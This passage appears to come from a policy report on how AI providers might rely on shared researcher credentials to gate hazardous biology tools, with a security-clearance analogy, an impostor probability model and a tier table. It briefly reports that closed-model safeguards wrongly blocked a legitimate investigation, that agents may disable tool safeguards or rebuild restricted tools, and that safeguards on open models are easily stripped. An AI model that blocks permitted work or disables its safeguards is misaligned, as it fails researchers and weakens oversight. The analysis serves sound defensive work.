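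People can also bypass the software. A reviewer under pressure may approve an application by hand, or a sales team may ask for an exception for a large customer. An engineer may copy the result of a check into a customer database as "verified scientist", and a year later a colleague may build a new product on that field without seeing the original claims. A technical standard does not prevent any of this because it governs only the exchange between organisations.

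Software also depends on someone's list of trusted issuers. Voisin and colleagues say that the Passport standards alone do not specify which issuers a clearinghouse should trust, and that the parties must agree separately on requirements, assessment and certification.

### What a reliance policy adds

In a reliance policy, an issuer states what others may and may not use its credentials for. Issuers of digital certificates have written similar documents for decades. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate Policy and Certification Practices Framework* (Chokhani, Ford and colleagues, 2003) gives an outline for two of them. A certificate policy states which community or type of application a certificate suits, and what everyone involved must do. A practice statement describes how one particular issuer meets those requirements. Several issuers can follow the same policy, and auditors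 can assess each against it.

Much of the outline would suit researcher credentials. It has places to list suitable uses, prohibited uses, and details about the holder that the issuer did not verify. Chokhani and colleagues recommend that a policy cover every topic in the outline, with "no stipulation" wherever the issuer has no rule. A reader can then tell a deliberate omission from an accidental one, which was not possible with the analyst's credential.

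They illustrate the idea with an imaginary scheme for airlines. Under a general-purpose policy, anyone in an airline's staff directory can get a certificate automatically and use it for routine email. Under a commercial-grade policy, which covers payments and contracts, only employees authorized to spend money qualify, and they must show a badge in person and keep their key on approved hardware. Both certificates correctly identify an airline employee, but payment software accepts only the one issued under the commercial-grade policy.

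Another of their examples shows how such limits protect the issuer. Suppose the US tax authority issues certificates for filing tax returns, and accepts occasionally giving one to an impostor because the harm would be small. Someone then uses a tax certificate to protect trade secrets worth millions, and a thief gets the secrets. The authority can argue that the loss is not its fault because the certificate was marked for tax filing only.

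The marking is meant to protect the issuer, but in researcher credentials it could also improve the provider's incentives. Cedar now saves thousands of hours by reading too much into a credential. If Cedar granted access to pathogen tools on the basis of an employment claim alone, even though the university's policy rules that out, it would find it much harder to share the blame with the university if something went wrong. Its lawyers and insurers would then have a reason to ask how it reads credentials.

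A policy can also stop trust from spreading. Chokhani and colleagues describe a case in which A trusts B, and B trusts C, but A does not want to be required to trust C. The certificate format lets A block B from declaring other issuers' policies equivalent to its own. A university could do something similar in its written terms by forbidding providers to present the university's claims to others as their own findings.

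Publishing such a document does not bind anyone. Chokhani and colleagues explain that these policies usually take effect as contract terms only if a separate agreement refers to them. Website certificates come with policies too, and they made no difference to visitors who saw only a padlock. An AI provider, by contrast, can sign an agreement with an issuer before accepting its first credential. The agreement might require a provider to:

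- use each claim only for the purposes the policy lists;
- check a claim's current status before opening a restricted function, and close access promptly when the claim lapses;
- keep the original claims with any internal label based on them;
- record which claims supported each approval, and let an auditor see the record.

The last duty makes the others enforceable, since a university would otherwise never find out that Cedar had misread its credential. The record need not expose anyone's research. KYR-Bio's log holds the requested scope, the decision and the reasons for it, but leaves out prompts, sequences and reviewers' notes. It also links each entry to the one before, so that later changes can be detected. An auditor could draw fifty of Cedar's approvals at random and ask which claims supported each one. If Cedar's only basis for an approval was that Birch had already approved the person,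 Cedar would be in breach of its agreement, and the auditor could catch the mistake before anyone came to harm.

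## How much of the access decision a provider should delegate

An auditor can catch Cedar relying on the wrong claims only if Cedar has decided in advance which parts of an access decision it may leave to others. It could share only identity checks. It could instead accept an institution's vouching for most uses, or a shared authorization within stated scopes. Whichever it chooses, it could still refuse all outside authorizations for its most hazardous tier.

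### Four positions on delegation

If providers share only identity checks, the checks can follow a public standard and give the same result whichever provider asks. A careless issuer can also do less damage, because each provider still reviews the applicant's job, project and record itself. NIST divides the work this way, leaving each service to judge whether a person is suitable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists identity verification as a possible safeguard in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), though in mid-2025 it still classed the measure as experimental.

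It would be arbitrary for a provider to delegate checking a virologist's date of birth but not her employment, because both are matters of fact. She would still have to do most of the paperwork.

Feldman and colleagues would delegate much more, by letting recognised institutions vouch for their researchers. The best argument for this is that a university knows the person behind the requests a provider receives. Edward You represented the FBI in the group that wrote the US government's 2010 guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026), he recalls that the group had to ask what people were ordering and with what intent. It developed lists and screens for the orders, where its expertise was stronger, and did much less about intent. A supervisor who sees the virologist every week could fill some of that gap. But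 the supervisor has probably never tested Birch's newest model, so the university can confirm that the virologist's vaccine project is real without knowing what the model would let her do.

Shared authorization would go further, because an outside reviewer would also decide which functions the virologist may use. Chew's KYR-Bio prototype works roughly like this, although each service can still apply its own policy. Carter and Butchello do not propose shared authorization, but it would fit their advice that platforms hosting biological tools apply transparent and consistent criteria for legitimate users. A platform with 20 protein tools of similar risk could decide once that the virologist may use them all. Carter and Butchello also want funders to offer cheap computing to developers who follow managed-access procedures.

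The argument for sharing access decisions is strongest for small academic groups, which rarely have anyone to review applications and would probably do no review otherwise. A shared reviewer would also see more cases and could run a single appeals process. Sharing decisions works only if a scope means the same thing for every tool it covers, which is plausible on one platform but much less so across rival companies.

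The argument against any outside authorization for the most hazardous tier is that only the developer has tested the current model, can watch how people use it, and can close an account within minutes. OpenAI comes closest to this position. Its application for the GPT-Rosalind model, *Request access*, goes to a member of its own team. OpenAI describes the model as a limited release and says that organisations it cannot admit may be eligible later. A refusal may therefore have nothing to do with the applicant, and other providers should not treat it as a warning.

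A provider also sells access, so it is hardly neutral about who should have it. Outsiders should therefore be able to block access to the top tier, even though they cannot grant it. If the virologist's university withdraws its support for her project, or a government bars her, the provider's approval should not be enough to give her access.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A provider could rely on the university to confirm who works there, accept a shared approval for a harmless tool, and still decide alone who may use its most dangerous functions.

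### Security clearance and need-to-know

The US government has divided the decision in a similar way for decades. Agencies accept each other's security clearances, but a clearance does not settle what its holder may read. Under Executive Order 13526, a person may see classified information only if three conditions hold:

- An agency head, or an official acting for one, has found the person eligible. This finding is the clearance.
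- The person has signed an approved nondisclosure agreement.
- The person has a need to know the information.

Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, makes security clearance eligibility portable by requiring US agencies to accept each other's background investigations and eligibility decisions, unless an agency has substantial information that the person may not meet the standards. Agencies may add requirements for especially sensitive programmes. A 2018 directive generally gives agencies five working days to decide whether to accept an existing clearance.

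Need-to-know is not portable, because the 1995 order defines it as a determination by an authorised holder of information that someone requires access to specific material for an official task. An analyst who moves from the State Department to the Navy can bring her clearance, but someone at the Navy who holds a given file must still decide whether she needs it. A researcher credential could serve as the clearance, and the AI provider, which holds the capability, would make the need-to-know decision.

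Agencies have much better reasons to trust each other's vetting than AI providers would have to trust a university's. The agencies belong to one government, investigate people to common standards, and can have people prosecuted for abusing a clearance. They also share a scale of harm, which AI providers don't have. Information is Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. If agencies still need a second check despite these advantages, AI providers probably have a greater need for one.

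The second check can exist on paper and fail in practice. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod and held a Top Secret clearance. His job did not include reading the intelligence on those networks, but his access let him do so. From 2022 he shared classified material, including documents about the war in Ukraine, on the online chat service Discord. Federal agents arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

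The Air Force's inspector general found that a colleague in his unit saw him taking notes on classified material in September 2022. Supervisors told him to stop, and later told him to stop looking into intelligence unrelated to his work. In January 2023 someone saw him viewing such material again. People in the unit did not give the full details to the security officials who could have cut off his access. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

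Teixeira's clearance may itself have been a mistake, since prosecutors said police had once refused him a firearms permit because of remarks he made at school. But even a sound clearance would not have entitled him to read reports on Ukraine, though in practice a clearance and a login were enough to open them. An AI provider would repeat the error if it let anyone with a valid researcher credential use every function of its software.

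Need-to-know rules can also be too strict. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that agencies had guarded information so closely before the attacks that they failed to connect what they knew, and it urged them to share more. A provider that made the virologist justify every request would lose much of the benefit of admitting her. Authorizing her by function avoids most of that loss.

### Five providers and one impostor

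To see what a second check adds, suppose five AI providers vet applicants separately, each catches 90% of impostors, and one impostor applies to all five. The chance that all five catch him is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so he has a 41% chance of gaining access to at least one. His chance of gaining access to all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

Now suppose the providers treat one shared credential as full clearance, and its issuer also catches 90% of impostors. An impostor then has a 10% chance of getting the credential, and if he gets it, all five providers admit him.

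Finally, suppose each of the five providers accepts the credential but adds an independent check that catches half of the impostors who hold it. An impostor with the credential then has a 97% chance of getting past at least one check and a 3% chance of getting past all five. Multiplying each by the 10% chance that he gets the credential gives the bottom row of the table.

| Arrangement | Enters at least one provider | Enters all five | Average number entered |
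|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate vettings | 41% | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| One credential as full clearance | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| One credential plus each provider's own check | 9.7% | 0.3% | 0.25 |

Separate vetting gives the impostor five chances to get into at least one provider. The shared credential leaves him only one chance, but it makes entry to all five 10,000 times as likely. Which approach is safer depends on the harm. If any one provider's tool is enough to cause it, the shared credential is safer than separate vetting, even with no second check. If the harm requires most or all of the tools together, treating the credential as full clearance is much worse. If the harm rises in proportion to the number of tools he reaches, the two are equally bad, because he enters 0.5 providers on average either way.

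A second check by each provider that catches only half of impostors with credentials greatly reduces an impostor's chance of getting into all five providers, but hardly changes his chance of getting into at least one. A provider whose tool could contribute to a catastrophe by itself therefore needs a strong check of its own. If each provider's check caught 90% instead, his chance of getting into at least one would fall to 4.1%.

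The figures for separate vetting hold only if fooling one provider makes an impostor no more likely to fool the next, but a forgery good enough for Alder will probably be good enough for Birch. In the extreme case, nine impostors in ten are so clumsy that every provider catches them, and the tenth is so skilled that none does. Each provider still catches 90%, but an impostor's chances of getting into at least one provider and of getting into all five are both 10%, as with the shared credential. In a milder case, one impostor in five is skilled and gets past each check half the time, while every provider catches the rest. The chances are then 19% and 0.6%.

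The arrangement with a second check depends on each check being independent of both the credential and the other reviewers' checks. If Cedar's reviewer only rereads the employment claim, or is less careful because the credential looks impressive, the extra check adds nothing and both chances return to 10%. If all five checks rest on one project plan that convinces either every reviewer or none, both chances are 5%. A conversation about the project is therefore more useful than a second look at the passport, and the five reviewers should not all rely on the same document.

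Other assumptions matter less but still change the results. The example gives the shared issuer the same 90% success rate as a single provider, although five providers could pay for a better issuer. If the issuer caught 98% of impostors and the second check stayed weak, an impostor would have a 1.9% chance of getting into at least one provider and a 0.06% chance of getting into all five. The example also assumes that providers do not tell each other whom they have caught. If they did, and the impostor applied to one at a time, separate vetting would let him in somewhere only if he fooled the first provider, a 10% chance. But an honest researcher whom one provider rejected by mistake would then lose access to all five.

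Most importantly, the example concerns impostors, and no arrangement of admission checks deals well with malicious insiders. A malicious insider has a real passport, a real post and perhaps a clean record, so an honest issuer would give him the credential. Only each provider's own check could then stop him, and if each check caught half of such people, he would have a 97% chance of getting into at least one of the five providers.

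### Layers beyond the provider

The *Preliminary Taxonomy* applies the same reasoning to safeguards in general. It recommends several layers of imperfect safeguards with "uncorrelated failure modes", so that a failure in one does not make a failure in the next more likely. RAND (2026), a US research organisation, turned this principle into a strategy in *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. It covers the worst cases, which RAND defines as events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, and it has nine parts:

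- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open models and managed-access programmes.
- One expands the screening of customers and products for the biological materials a weapon would need.
- Three aim to deter attackers, through early warning of outbreaks, a rapid response, and the ability to trace an attack to its source.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs among companies and governments.

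A researcher credential supports only one of the nine measures in RAND's strategy, managed access. RAND expects access limits to work best against a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group or a state can get around them, so deterrence may work better against those attackers. The strategy relies on an assessment of how much each measure would hinder different kinds of attacker, which nobody could fully test. Still, it suggests that providers should not keep adding paperwork for honest researchers in the hope of stopping a state.

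RAND also wants companies to pool warning signs. According to its key findings, reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, activity spread over several AI models and DNA suppliers can look ambiguous to each company but worrying when seen as a whole. A credential would help by giving companies a common identifier for each person, but it would reduce privacy. One compromise would be a body that receives only serious flags, each filed under a code for the credential holder, and alerts the companies when several of them have flagged the same code. It would see no prompts, and most researchers would never appear in its records.

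### Delay, and access in an outbreak

Every check a provider keeps takes time. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) also raises the concern that RAND's strategy could slow science by restricting what is now public. Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, told Axios that she wants large new projects to produce biological data for curing diseases, with tiers of access so that legitimate scientists can reach the most sensitive datasets.

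The objection is hardest to answer in an outbreak. If health officials identify a new virus on a Friday evening, the virologist might need design tools from three providers by morning. Something similar has already happened in cybersecurity. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a hack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then turned to models it could run itself.

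A credential would save time that Friday because the three providers would not need to check the virologist's passport or phone her university. They would still have to decide whether she needs the function, which a reviewer on call could do within an hour or so. Better still, providers could approve named outbreak teams in advance, with the approvals taking effect only when a public-health agency confirms an outbreak. The agency would only have to confirm a fact it is competent to judge, because the provider would already have made the access decision.

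OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a step in this direction, giving vetted partners access to advanced capabilities to build biodefence tools. An emergency approval should cover only hosted tools and expire after a few days unless the provider renews it. A provider should not let an emergency override its own decision on the top tier, because hurried reviewers are more likely to make mistakes.

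### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody has to pass vetting to use one. Guerra's team tested several of these models and found them quite close in capability to the leading closed models. In an interview with RAND, she called removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost." If that is right, the virologist may wonder why she should prove anything to Anthropic when a malicious person can avoid vetting altogether.

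Guerra answers that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test an agent, and release it. This is a good reason to keep other defences, such as screening DNA orders. But it does not quite answer the virologist, because if the information matters so little, closed models should not need to restrict it either.

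Restricting a function is useful only to the extent that the function adds to what people can already get. If a free model is just as good at a task, restricting the task burdens researchers and protects almost nobody, so the provider should lower the access tier for it. Vetting still matters when the provider's own model is clearly better. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that safeguards on closed models may eventually become obsolete as other developers build equally capable models without them. Researcher credentials would then become less useful, at least for general scientific advice.

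Providers will find this comparison difficult because developers of open models publish little of the evidence it needs. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the practices they looked for, and most met none. Until someone tests open models for this purpose, a provider cannot be sure whether its top tier protects anything that an open model lacks, so it should be more cautious about lowering the requirements for that tier than for the ones below it.

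### Agents that may reproduce restricted tools

A provider can deny the virologist access to a restricted tool, but another company's AI agent might be able to build her something similar. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) that advanced AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from public sources, or restore capabilities that developers deliberately removed. It concludes that this could weaken controls that rely mainly on restricting individual tools or datasets.

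The warning is about what agents may become able to do, but the evidence so far covers an earlier stage. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents can already handle initial interactions with biological tools, which could reduce the expertise people need. They recommend targeted tests of agents' design abilities. An agent that can operate an existing tool is still some way from being able to rebuild one it has never had access to.

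If agents do get that far, an authorization tied to a named tool will stop the virologist from using Cedar's tool but will not cover an agent that does the same job under another name. This is another reason to define authorizations by function. The company that runs the agent would then have to decide whether she may use that function, even if it considers its product a coding assistant and has never vetted a biologist.

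The Forum also doubts that safeguards inside individual tools will be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. For higher-risk work it suggests access restrictions, more layers of authorization, logging and human review. Monitoring would need to follow an agent's use of tools, code and data over many steps, because a single exchange may not show what the agent is doing. A provider cannot delegate any of that to an issuer, because the issuer never sees the session.

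### Monitoring against admission

Some people would conclude that providers should put less effort into deciding whom to admit and more into monitoring what users do. A provider decides on admission once, when it knows least about the person, but monitoring gives it new evidence every day. Monitoring can also catch malicious insiders, who pass every factual check. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could have supported work on biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. Anthropic could do this partly because its models run on systems it controls.

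According to the Forum's taxonomy, it is hard to detect abuse accurately without invading users' privacy or flagging harmless research, and monitoring becomes more difficult as access widens. Monitoring may also come too late if a single answer could do serious damage, because the user already has the answer by the time the provider finds it in a log.

Admission and monitoring also depend on each other. Carter and Butchello describe managed access as the foundation for monitoring, because a developer can't monitor the use of a fully open tool. Users also declare a purpose at admission, which reviewers can compare with later requests. How a provider should divide its resources depends mainly on whether it can limit the damage after noticing a problem. If a tool is hosted and misusing it would take months of suspicious requests, monitoring should get most of the resources. If users can download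 the weights, or if single answers are dangerous by themselves, the provider has to get the admission decision right.

### What to accept from outside, tier by tier

The table below is an inference from this evidence, not a standard that any provider or government has published. Its three tiers are low-hazard tools, such as one that predicts whether two proteins interact; dual-use tools, such as one that designs gene-therapy viruses; and the most hazardous tools a provider offers, such as those trained on dangerous pathogens. The table excludes content that a model should refuse to give anyone, because no claim in a credential should unlock it.

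Purpose has its own row because it is the closest equivalent to need-to-know. An institution can confirm that a project exists, but the provider has to judge whether the project needs the function. The top tier is stricter than Carter and Butchello's framework, which would let people use a high-risk tool through an API without a specific project. It is stricter because, in the five-provider example, a weak second check did almost nothing to stop an impostor who needed only one provider to grant access.

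Shared authorization for dual-use tools is the least certain entry. Until providers agree on what a function such as "viral design" includes, they cannot know what an outside reviewer has approved. If they wrote common definitions and audited the reviewer against them, accepting its decisions could be reasonable and would save small developers a lot of work.

| Claim | Low hazard | Dual-use | Most hazardous |
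|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Accept; an online check is enough | Accept at IAL2 or above | Accept at IAL3, and require a hardware key at login |
| Affiliation | Accept a login from the institution | Accept if it names the post and the institution confirmed it within the past month | Accept on the same terms, and speak to the institution |
| Training | Not needed | Accept the record; the provider decides which courses count and how recent they must be | Same as for dual-use |
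| Trustworthiness | Not needed | Accept named, dated findings only; the provider decides how much weight they carry | Same as for dual-use; a good finding never reduces monitoring |
| Purpose | Not needed | Accept confirmation that the project exists; the provider decides whether it needs the function | The provider reads the project documents and questions the researcher |
| Authorization | Accept a shared authorization within its stated scope | The provider decides, unless it shares written definitions with a reviewer it can audit | The provider decides, for a named project and period; outsiders can block access but not grant it |
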